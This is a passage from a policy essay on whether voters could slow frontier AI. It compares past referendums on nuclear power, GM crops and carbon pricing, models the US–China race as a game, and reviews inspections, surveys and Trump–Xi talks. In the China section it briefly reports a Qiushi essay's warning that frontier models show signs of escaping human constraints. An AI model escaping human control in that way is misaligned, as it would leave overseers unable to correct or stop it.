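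Congress could also undo some of what the states have done. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers nationwide to publish safety frameworks but override state laws on AI development for three years. States could not pass anything stricter during those years, which may be the most important for the technology. Trahan says the bill should be "just the start". Some safety advocates and Democrats oppose it because of the override, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, won't accept an override if the federal standard is too weak.

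### Since the election

Republicans still controlled both chambers in the month after the election because the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Cruz had said that any committee vote on the Senate's safety bill would have to wait until after the election, but no law limiting frontier development had passed by early December. A rule aimed at China did take effect on November 19. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On December 3 Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, as The Washington Sun reported. These measures could slow Chinese developers without requiring American developers to slow down.

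A Democratic Congress may be tougher on data centres than on training. On Newsweek's scorecard, the two parties have similar average views on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. On national security, where a high score means support for competing with China, Democrats average 3.9 and Republicans 4.4 (*Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade*, 2026). Replacing Republicans with Democrats should therefore change policy most on electricity bills and construction. However, party leaders can be more determined than their average member, and Jeffries did call for slowing down.

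Two bills already in Congress would give the new majority quite different powers over developers. One, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The other, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The second bill comes closer to slowing development, but its shutdown power would apply to models that already exist, and neither bill would set a general pace for AI development.

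Any bill also needs many more supporters than have spoken up. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Amram used Claude to grade the statements and checked nearly all of the senators' grades, but fewer of the House members'.

| | Have taken catastrophic risk seriously | Needed to pass a bill | Needed to override a veto |
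|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 42 | 60, to end debate | 67 |
| House | 120 | 218 | 290 |

Some of the 42 senators who have made statements about catastrophe may not vote for a slowdown, because they may want nothing stronger than testing. But members who have said nothing may follow their party's leaders. Amram thinks some congressional action in 2027 is achievable, especially if another accident or public resignation increases pressure. If Trump still opposed a slowdown, its supporters would need to win over at least 25 more senators or attach it to a spending or defence bill that he couldn't easily veto.

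## What publics did when they controlled other risky technologies

Some voters have had far more direct control over a risky technology than Americans have over frontier AI. They could stop a nuclear plant or a genetically modified (GM) crop with a single vote, or they owned the plant or the oil themselves. Many also had a fair idea of what they would give up by being cautious, so their choices are better evidence than polls of what publics do when caution requires sacrifices.

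### Votes that stopped a technology

In 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, that could have supplied about a tenth of the country's electricity. On November 5 voters rejected opening it by 50.5% to 49.5%. The plant had cost 5.2 billion schillings, about €1.4 billion in today's money, and has never run. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and efforts to lift the ban faded after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

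Only 30,000 votes separated the two sides, and some people were probably voting on the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. He wanted to open the nuclear plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they liked nuclear power. He stayed in office, and his party won 51% of the vote in the next year's election, so voters evidently didn't punish him for the wasted money or the higher cost of replacing the power. Austria had plenty of hydropower, and its electricity companies built a coal-fired station a few kilometres away.

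Italians voted on nuclear power in 1987, a year after Chernobyl. The three referendum questions covered who could choose sites for plants, payments to towns that accepted one, and whether the state electricity company could join nuclear projects abroad. None proposed closing the country's reactors. Between 72% and 81% voted for the anti-nuclear side, and by 1990 the government had closed every plant. Politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, so a public can slow a technology without voting directly on whether to stop it.

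In 2008 a new Italian government tried to restart nuclear power, with plans for as many as ten reactors. It put the cost of the earlier phase-out at more than €50 billion. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, voters repealed the government's nuclear law by 94% to 6%. That margin overstates support for repeal, because an Italian repeal vote counts only if at least half the electorate takes part, which encourages opponents of repeal to stay at home. Still, slightly more than half of all registered voters voted for repeal.

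Italy has since become less cautious about nuclear power. In September 2026 the Senate voted 81–51 for a law that prepares for new reactors, as Zampano reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law doesn't authorise any reactor, and construction is still years away, so the 1987 vote has delayed new Italian reactors by at least four decades. Meanwhile, according to Zampano, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants.

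The Swiss gave up even less when they voted on GM crops. In November 2005 nearly 56% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing them commercially, against the government's advice. Swiss farmers weren't growing any, most shoppers didn't want them, and researchers could still run field trials. The government then paid for a national research programme, which reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment, and only modest benefits for farmers. Parliament kept extending the moratorium anyway, and it was still in force twenty years after the vote, which suggests that evidence of safety may do little to end a ban when few people want the banned product.

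### Votes in which costs won

Seven years earlier, two-thirds of Swiss voters had rejected a much broader ban on gene technology. The Gene Protection Initiative of 1998 would have outlawed GM animals, including those used in medical research, as well as the release of GM organisms into the environment and patents on them. Switzerland has a large drug industry, and the campaign against the initiative warned of lost jobs and cures. Scientists also marched against it.

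These two votes are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, since they were held in the same country, on the same technology, only seven years apart. Voters accepted a ban on a product nobody was selling, and rejected one that threatened an industry many people worked in and medicines they might need. The government had also promised stricter regulation as an alternative to the 1998 ban, and parliament kept that promise by passing a gene technology law in 2003.

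California's Proposition 37 of 2012 would have required labels on many GM foods. It lost with 48.6% of the vote, even though it wouldn't have stopped anyone from growing or selling them. Food and seed companies spent about $46 million against it, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and told voters that it would add up to $400 a year to a family's grocery bill. Supporters disputed that figure, which came from a study the opponents had paid for, but voters who couldn't tell who was right could avoid the risk by voting no. Congress passed a weaker national labelling law in 2016.

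Voters in Washington State rejected a price on carbon emissions in 2016 and again in 2018. The measures would have slowed the use of an old technology rather than the arrival of a new one, but they are useful evidence because voters could easily see the cost. Each price would have started at $15 a ton, or about 13 cents on a gallon of petrol. The 2016 measure would have returned nearly all the money, mainly by cutting the sales tax, and got 41% of the vote. The 2018 measure would have spent the money on clean energy and similar projects, and got 43% after oil companies paid for most of a $31 million campaign against it.

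Giving the money back didn't win over a majority of voters, even though many households would have roughly broken even. Some environmental groups opposed the 2016 measure because it raised no money for their priorities, so its defeat wasn't entirely due to the cost. But voters noticed the price at the pump more readily than a slightly lower sales tax. Compensation for an AI slowdown could have the same problem if people saw their pensions fall but had to work out what they had received in return.

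### How support falls during a campaign

Several of these measures began with a clear lead. The table compares early polls with the results, and adds Washington State's vote on GM labels and two Swiss votes on nuclear power. The early polls are from the *Los Angeles Times* and the University of Southern California, the Seattle pollster Elway, and the Swiss institute gfs.bern.

| Measure | Support in early poll | Support in the vote | Change |
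|---|---|---|---|
| GM labels, California, 2012 | 61% | 49% | −12 |
| GM labels, Washington, 2013 | 66% | 49% | −17 |
| Closing all Swiss reactors by 2029, 2016 | 57% | 46% | −11 |
| Banning new Swiss reactors, 2017 | 61% | 58% | −3 |
| Carbon fee, Washington, 2018 | 50% | 43% | −7 |

The average fall is ten points. In California, 25% opposed labels in September and 51% voted against them in November. Only 14% had been undecided, so if the poll was accurate and the same people voted, at least 12% of voters must have switched from supporting labels to opposing them.

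Support fell least for the 2017 Swiss ban on new reactors. The ban was part of a broader energy law and closed no existing plant, and no company was about to build a new one. The 2016 initiative would have shut reactors that supplied about a third of the country's electricity. Support probably fell further for the initiative mainly because it would have caused more disruption, although the 2017 law also had the government's backing.

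If support for AI measures fell by the same ten points, a pause that began with the 52% in CNBC's poll would fall to about 42% and lose. Safety rules that began with the 80% in Gallup's survey would still win with about 70%. Support for an AI measure could fall further than it did for the measures in the table, because AI companies could afford a much larger campaign. It could also fall less, because four of the five measures in the table are well known partly because they lost a lead, and measures that keep their lead attract less attention.

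Voters who are unsure also tend to choose whatever is already in place, which usually hurts a proposed restriction but can protect an existing one. Washington State's voters rejected carbon pricing in 2016 and 2018, and the legislature passed it in 2021 without asking them. In 2024 they voted 62% to 38% against repealing the law, even though supporters of repeal blamed it for expensive petrol. Some voters had probably changed their minds about the climate, and the state was already spending the money on things voters would lose if the law were repealed.

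The wording of an AI ballot could therefore decide a close vote. Doubtful voters will tend to let developers continue if the ballot asks whether to stop them, but the same doubts will count against developers if they need voters' consent first, as the Statement on Superintelligence would require. In Austria, too, the plant's supporters needed a yes vote.

### Whether caution lasted in Sweden and Switzerland

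Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States. Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, describes a ballot with three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. The first two, which together received 58% of the vote, let the country expand from six reactors to twelve before phasing them out. The third, which received 38.7%, would have stopped the expansion and closed the existing reactors within ten years. Parliament then scheduled the last closure for 2010.

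After Chernobyl, the Swedish government chose 1995 and 1996 for the first two reactor closures. Industry and trade unions objected. Bergenäs cites an estimate that an early phase-out would cost more than 200 billion kronor, double electricity prices for paper and steel makers, and put 50,000 to 100,000 people out of work. He thinks going ahead would have been "political suicide". Politicians dropped the two dates in 1991 and the 2010 deadline in 1997, according to the state power company Vattenfall. Only two reactors closed under the policy, in 1999 and 2005.

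In 2009 the government formally gave up the phase-out. By then 62% of Swedes supported nuclear power and 19% opposed it. In June 2026 the state decided to pay up to 1.8 billion kronor for 60% of a company that plans to build three small reactors, and it may put in another 34.3 billion during construction (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). The Centre Party led the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s. On November 29, 2026 it agreed to join a government that will continue to expand nuclear power (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026).

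Sweden is the best example of a public that wanted caution but stuck with nuclear power when caution became expensive. But Swedes mainly chose to keep the plants they already had. Sweden hasn't opened a new one since 1985, and the first of the planned reactors isn't due until the mid-2030s, a gap of about fifty years. Voters are only partly responsible for that gap. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* notes that owners announced the closure of four reactors by 2020 because they were becoming less profitable. Companies have little reason to build new plants when existing ones lose money.

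Swiss voters have also treated new reactors differently from existing ones. In 1990 they approved a ten-year moratorium on new reactors but refused, on the same day, to phase out the old ones. In 2003 they refused to extend the moratorium. After Fukushima they rejected a 2029 deadline for closing the existing plants, then voted to ban new ones and let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe.

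That ban may not last. By June 2026 nearly 60% of the Swiss supported new nuclear plants, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss public sentiment swings in favour of nuclear energy* (2026). In the same month the lower house of parliament voted 108–87 to lift the ban. The energy minister argued that the country needed the option for its long-term supply, particularly given the war in Ukraine (World Radio Switzerland, *Parliament now says yes to nuclear power*). Members of parliament had earlier voted 100–97 to send the proposal back to find out who would pay for new plants. No country has built one without state support, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament wants funding details on nuclear power*.

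Opponents of lifting the Swiss ban on new reactors needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and said they had collected more than 131,800 (World Nuclear News, *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors*, 2026). Switzerland will vote on February 28, 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). This time a yes vote would lift the ban, so a ten-point fall in support during the campaign could leave it in place even though most people now favor nuclear power.

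In both countries an accident helped to produce restrictions, and fear then faded over ten or fifteen years as worries about energy and the climate grew. That is a short time for an industry that takes a decade to build a plant, but frontier AI developers finish a new model every few months, so even a temporary wave of caution could slow them a great deal. Swedish and Swiss voters were also reluctant to close working plants, which suggests that limiting future models would be easier to sustain than withdrawing models people already use.

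### Public owners in Sacramento, Norway and Alaska

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public electricity company in California whose customers elect its board, owned the Rancho Seco nuclear plant. The plant broke down so often that over its lifetime it produced less than 40% of the power it could have. After a serious fault in 1985 it stood idle for more than two years, and electricity rates roughly doubled within a few years. In 1988 customers narrowly agreed to give the plant another 18 months. In June 1989 they voted by 53% to 47% to stop running it, and the company shut it down the next day.

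A private owner might also have closed a plant that performed this badly, but its customers would have had no vote on the decision. Sacramento's customers could also buy power from other utilities, and the district later invested in energy saving and solar panels. Safety mattered to many of them, but they had voted to keep the plant in 1988. The main change over the following year was that the plant kept failing, so its cost may have decided the vote to close it.

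Norway's state oil company, founded in 1972, has been far more profitable. In 1974 the Norwegian government told parliament that the country should extract oil at a "moderate pace", because a rush of money could damage other industries and communities. It suggested a ceiling equivalent to about 90 million tonnes of oil a year. Production passed that level around 1990 and was more than twice as high in the early 2000s. Successive elected governments, rather than a referendum, overrode the ceiling by approving one field after another, and voters elected parties that supported the new fields.

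The state now saves its oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for every Norwegian, and the fund's returns pay for a large part of public spending. But governments have for years kept oil companies out of the waters around the Lofoten islands, where drilling would hurt fishing and tourism. A public owner can refuse a project that hurts another source of income and still want the industry to grow.

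Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into a permanent fund and has sent nearly every resident a cheque each year since 1982, usually for between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Alaskans defend this money, and in 1999 about 83% of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. In 2020, 58% voted against higher taxes on the largest oil fields, after the industry warned that the taxes would discourage drilling.

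Alaskans may support drilling for reasons other than the dividend. Oil also pays for most of the state's public services and many of its jobs, and Texans support drilling without a dividend. But the dividend gives people with no connection to the industry a reason to care whether it does well. Norway's government sincerely planned to go slowly, but abandoned the plan as the income grew. Public owners in Sacramento and Norway made opposite decisions largely because the reactor was losing them money in Sacramento, while oil was making Norwegians rich.

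If that is right, a public stake in AI companies would make voters more willing to slow the companies while they lose money and less willing once they pay the public well. Sanders's proposed fund would pay about as much as Alaska's, and in the earlier example a slowdown would cost each person about $200 a year.

That is a small sum compared with a risk of death. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, someone with 40 years left should value them at $10 million, and should be willing to give up $200 a year to cut their yearly chance of dying by one in 50,000. The dividend shouldn't change the mind of a voter who seriously fears a catastrophe. But voters would be certain of the smaller cheque and unsure about the risk, and the companies would remind them of the lost money at every election.

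The dividend from Sanders's fund would also depend more on the pace of AI than Alaska's does on the pace of oil drilling. Alaska's fund owns shares and property around the world, so a year of slow drilling hardly affects the next cheque, and Norway's fund invests only abroad. Sanders's fund would hold stakes in the AI companies themselves.

The fund could weaken this link by selling its AI shares and buying others, but it would then lose the votes that were supposed to give the public control. Alternatively, the government could keep the shares and promise everyone a fixed payment, whatever the shares were worth. The treasury would then bear the cost of a slowdown instead of voters, which would give officials more reason to resist one. A fixed payment still seems the better choice for a public that wants to be able to slow AI, because voters could replace officials who resisted.

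### The nuclear freeze votes of 1982

Unlike these publics, American voters risked falling behind a military rival when they voted on nuclear weapons in 1982. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. Wisconsin voters approved a version of this "freeze" in September. On November 2 voters in eight other states did the same, and only Arizona's rejected it. About 60% of everyone who voted on the question was in favour, but only 52% in California.

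A freeze could have put the United States at a military disadvantage, but the proposal removed most of that risk by requiring the Soviet Union to stop too. A poll by *The New York Times* and CBS News that May had found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but most of them opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Similarly, respondents today want AI to slow down but are divided once a question mentions falling behind China.

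The 1982 freeze votes were advisory, and no freeze followed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and Congress kept funding new missiles. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many people who voted for the freeze in 1982 must have voted for Reagan two years later, when the economy was growing strongly.

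Historians disagree about how much difference the campaign made. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation and gentler language about the Soviet Union. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), gives much more weight to Reagan's own long-standing wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and made concessions that earlier leaders had refused. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons would have.

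These accounts are partly compatible. Reagan began to speak more about peace in early 1984, with an election coming, but an agreement still needed a willing Soviet leader. The votes probably had more effect on what the president wanted to be seen negotiating than on what American factories built. A comparable success for AI would be a president starting serious talks with China while domestic developers continued at full speed.

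### How AI compares

The table sets out four features that could explain the results.

| Case | Substitute | Visible local harm | Military rival | Who received the revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian reactor, 1978 | Hydropower and coal | Feared, none yet | No | Mostly public utilities | Stopped |
| Italian reactors, 1987 and 2011 | Imported power | Fallout from Chernobyl | No | State utility in 1987 | Stopped for decades |
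| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | Ordinary crops | None | No | Mostly foreign seed companies | Stopped |
| Swiss gene technology, 1998 | Few in medical research | None | No | Swiss drug companies and staff | Continued |
| California GM labels, 2012 | Organic food | None | No | Food and seed companies | Voters refused labels |
| Washington carbon price, 2016 and 2018 | Few for most drivers | Little | No | Oil companies | Voters refused the price |
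| Rancho Seco, 1989 | Power from other utilities | Breakdowns and high bills | No | Customers, at a loss | Stopped |
| Norwegian and Alaskan oil | None for the income | Some risk to fisheries | No | Citizens | Continued |
| Nuclear weapons, 1982 | Existing weapons | None | Yes | Weapons makers | Continued |
| Frontier AI | Today's models | Little from training | Yes | Developers and investors | Undecided |

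The availability of a good substitute fits the results best. Every public that stopped something could get nearly the same benefit elsewhere, and most of those that carried on could not. California is an exception because it carried on despite having a substitute, though voters there were only deciding on a label. This pattern suggests that people would favour caution on AI if they saw the current model as a good substitute for the next one. They would be much less likely to favour it if they expected the next model to find a cure that nothing else could.

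Voters don't seem to need visible harm before they restrict a technology. The Swiss banned GM crops that had hurt nobody, and Austrians rejected a nuclear plant that had never run. Harm near home also makes people act, as the votes on data centres show, but fear of a distant accident can be enough. Training a frontier model does little visible damage to anyone nearby, so a limit on training would depend on that kind of fear.

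Voters tend to favor speed when they or their employers receive the revenue. Most of the money from AI goes to developers and investors, which should make restrictions easier to pass than in Norway. But those investors include Americans with retirement savings, so AI falls between Swiss GM crops, which few voters profited from, and Alaskan oil.

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that voters stopped is that a rival is also developing AI. Of the earlier cases, only the nuclear freeze involved a rival. A single advisory vote can't show what would happen if voters had the power to decide, but this one suggests they would insist that both sides slow down.

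Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, and they aren't a fair sample. People remember Austria because it abandoned a finished nuclear plant, but few remember that in 1976 voters in seven American states, including California, rejected measures to restrict nuclear power, most by large margins. Maine's voters rejected closing the state's only nuclear plant three times in the 1980s. Those ten votes alone would suggest that the public never stops nuclear power, though two of the seven states, Montana and Oregon, passed restrictions by 1980.

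Looking only at famous votes also misses the times when politicians acted to avoid losing one. Days before California's June 1976 vote on restricting nuclear power, the governor signed a milder law that banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. Voters then rejected the stricter measure by two to one. The federal government still has no permanent site for the waste, and California has not built another reactor apart from those already under way.

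## Whether one country's voters can slow AI while others continue

An American who wants AI to slow down everywhere can vote only on what happens in the United States. If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the danger would fall by less than that voter hoped, because the Chinese developers would still be building more capable models. The United States could also lose its lead. The same person can therefore tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, support a treaty to slow it, and vote against slowing it at home.

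### Two versions of the race

A national law could bind both companies in Grace's game, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. Each country therefore has to decide whether to slow AI while guessing what the other will do.

Suppose everyone would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both countries slow down, 15% if only one races and 20% if both race. A country that races alone also benefits from its lead, and the other country loses the same amount. With these made-up numbers, two voters who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. The table gives each voter's expected score.

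| | Voter who values the lead at 15 points | Voter who values the lead at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries slow | −5 | −5 |
| Home races, rival slows | 0 | −7 |
| Home slows, rival races | −30 | −23 |
| Both countries race | −20 | −20 |

The first voter should want to race whatever the rival does, like Grace's companies at a 10% chance of disaster. Two countries of such voters would end up at −20, although everyone would have preferred −5, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The second voter would rather do what the rival does, like Grace's companies at 50%. This is an assurance game, in which each side mainly needs to know that the other will keep its word.

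With these risks, anyone who values the lead at more than 10 points is in the first game, and anyone who values it at between 5 and 10 is in the second. Anyone who values it at less than 5 should want their country to slow down even alone. That last group shrinks if one racing country is nearly as dangerous as two. If the chance of catastrophe with a single racer were 19%, only people who valued the lead at less than one point should want to slow down alone.

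People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the assurance game. In the CFR interview, Connor Martin describes the leading American companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma because neither will slow down without some assurance about the other. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance wouldn't help, because each company would race even if it were certain the other had stopped. Companies that would slow down once reassured are in an assurance game, which is much easier to solve.

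Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins belongs to the first game. Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks Xi Jinping sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. The view Chen attributes to Xi also belongs to the first game. American voters' answers to questions about China suggest that their views are more mixed, and many of them may be in the second game even if Trump isn't.

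### What verification would have to do

A voter in the second game still needs enough trust that the rival will comply. If the rival keeps to an agreement with probability *q*, the voter who values the lead at 8 points gets an average of −23 + 18*q* from slowing down and −20 + 13*q* from racing. Slowing down is better only when *q* is above 60%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that China would comply should therefore vote against slowing down, even though they would like both countries to do it.

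Inspections can change that vote even if the voter's opinion of China stays the same. Suppose inspectors catch cheating early enough for the home country to start racing again before it has lost anything, so that it scores −20 instead of −23. The voter should then accept the agreement if inspectors would catch cheating at least 56% of the time. The required rate is lower if inspections also deter the rival from cheating.

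The voter who values the lead at 15 points is harder to persuade. Proof that China had slowed down would make racing more attractive, because the United States would be racing alone. To persuade this voter, inspections have to cover both countries. If China would quickly discover American cheating and start racing again, neither country could race alone for long. The choice would then be between −5 and −20, and even this voter should accept the agreement.

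Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketches how inspectors could check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were working on, and developers would keep records of their training. Inspectors would then pick some chips and check that the records explained the saved copies. If a secret run used 5% of a country's declared chips, a random check of only 60 chips would miss it less than 5% of the time.

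Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Inspectors would have to count chips from the factory onwards, which becomes harder as China makes more of its own. They would also see very little of the research that lets developers get more from the same computing power.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar difficulty with nuclear tests. In 1963 they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, and continued testing underground. A first agreement on AI might likewise cover huge data centres and exclude research. That would slow the frontier somewhat, and voters could be fairly confident that the other side was complying.

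### What people in other countries want

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best comparison of public opinion on AI rules across countries. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether they came from governments or technology firms, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

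A majority preference doesn't always produce a large gap in such experiments. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. But in about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, respondents must have chosen safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
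|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

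People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI, and support was highest in China, the UK and the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but by so little that it could easily have been chance. The five countries whose people prefer international rules don't set the pace of frontier AI development, and in the two that do, citizens aren't pushing their governments towards the kind of agreement a coordinated slowdown would need.

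The experiment wasn't about speed. A person can want safety to come first in police use of face recognition and have no opinion about the next training run. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Officials and legislators mostly come from that group, which may partly explain why their policies are less cautious than the public prefers.

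*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2026), found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index 2025*, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The Chinese figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because online surveys there reach mostly educated city dwellers.

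Giving voters in the more excited countries control over AI might speed up its use without affecting the frontier much. Indonesia and Mexico have no frontier developers, but their governments could offer land and electricity to companies that American towns had turned away, and their citizens could buy more subscriptions. Both would help companies develop the next model. People who are excited about AI products also don't necessarily want fewer rules. Indians and Brazilians preferred safety to innovation when they had to choose.

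China is the exception because it has both an enthusiastic public and developers near the frontier. These surveys give little reason to expect that Chinese citizens would slow AI if they could vote on its pace. They might well ask for both strict national rules and fast development, which is close to what their government already promises.

In some countries, voters who are nervous about AI have more influence over it than the size of their country's AI industry suggests. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government restricted sales of those machines, it could slow AI developers everywhere, but only after some years, because chip factories would keep using the machines they have. Dutch voters would also have to accept harm to one of their country's most valuable companies.

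### China's position

Nobody in China can vote out the leaders who decide how fast its AI developers may go. This could make a slowdown either easier or harder. Between 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government imposed rules on its internet companies that helped reduce their value by more than a trillion dollars, and it didn't have to worry about the next election. But if its leaders want AI to advance quickly, worried citizens have no reliable way to stop them.

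Chinese officials take the danger seriously. They were already preparing for some of the risks of AI escaping human control when Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On November 3, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

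Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing AI development, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's view and doesn't signal a change of policy.

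Chinese officials have rejected the idea. On September 14 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. Chinese commentators suspected a trick. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, said American companies all want others to slow down while they continue. Amodei gave them some reason to be suspicious by asking for tighter limits on chip sales to China in the same essay.

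Chinese developers don't sound as if they are about to stop, either. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself a very plain idea. Chinese companies seem to the blogger to take human-level AI seriously now, but not yet to think much about AI far beyond it. If so, they would see less danger in racing than Amodei does, and Chinese leaders who listen to them are more likely to be playing the first game.

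China also has reason to distrust an American promise, because voters can elect a president who abandons it, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Democratic control therefore makes it harder to reassure a rival. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be more convincing than a presidential statement, but it would need 67 votes, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

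Xi visited Washington on September 23–25, less than two weeks after the heads of the American companies called for a slowdown. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives much the same account as the White House.

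Neither agreement limits what anyone can build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that officials hadn't made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave regulation unchanged and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

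Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share their methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The next day, Trump said they had agreed to some "joint guardrails".

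The only guardrail that anyone described concerns weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent's statement that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell from a missile launch whether a person or a program approved it. A limit on large training runs would be easier to verify, but the governments haven't announced talks about one.

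These meetings should do little to change the mind of a voter who expects China to cheat, since an alert channel carries only what a government chooses to report. Shared testing methods could be more useful later. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries hadn't yet agreed on which models to test or how. They would need to settle that before writing a slowdown agreement that depended on what a model can do.

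The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Announcing even a small exchange of inspectors there would probably do more to make American voters accept a slowdown than another statement about human control.

### What slowing alone would cost

What the United States would lose by slowing alone depends first on how far ahead it is, which nobody knows very precisely. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%. But that is a difference in test scores, and voters need to know how many months it represents. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

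The lead could now be shorter. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi thought two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier. The lead could also be longer than public tests suggest. American developers have unreleased models, and a Chinese developer that trains on the answers of American models may do better on familiar tests than on new work. A test also measures the gap poorly once both countries' models get nearly everything right.

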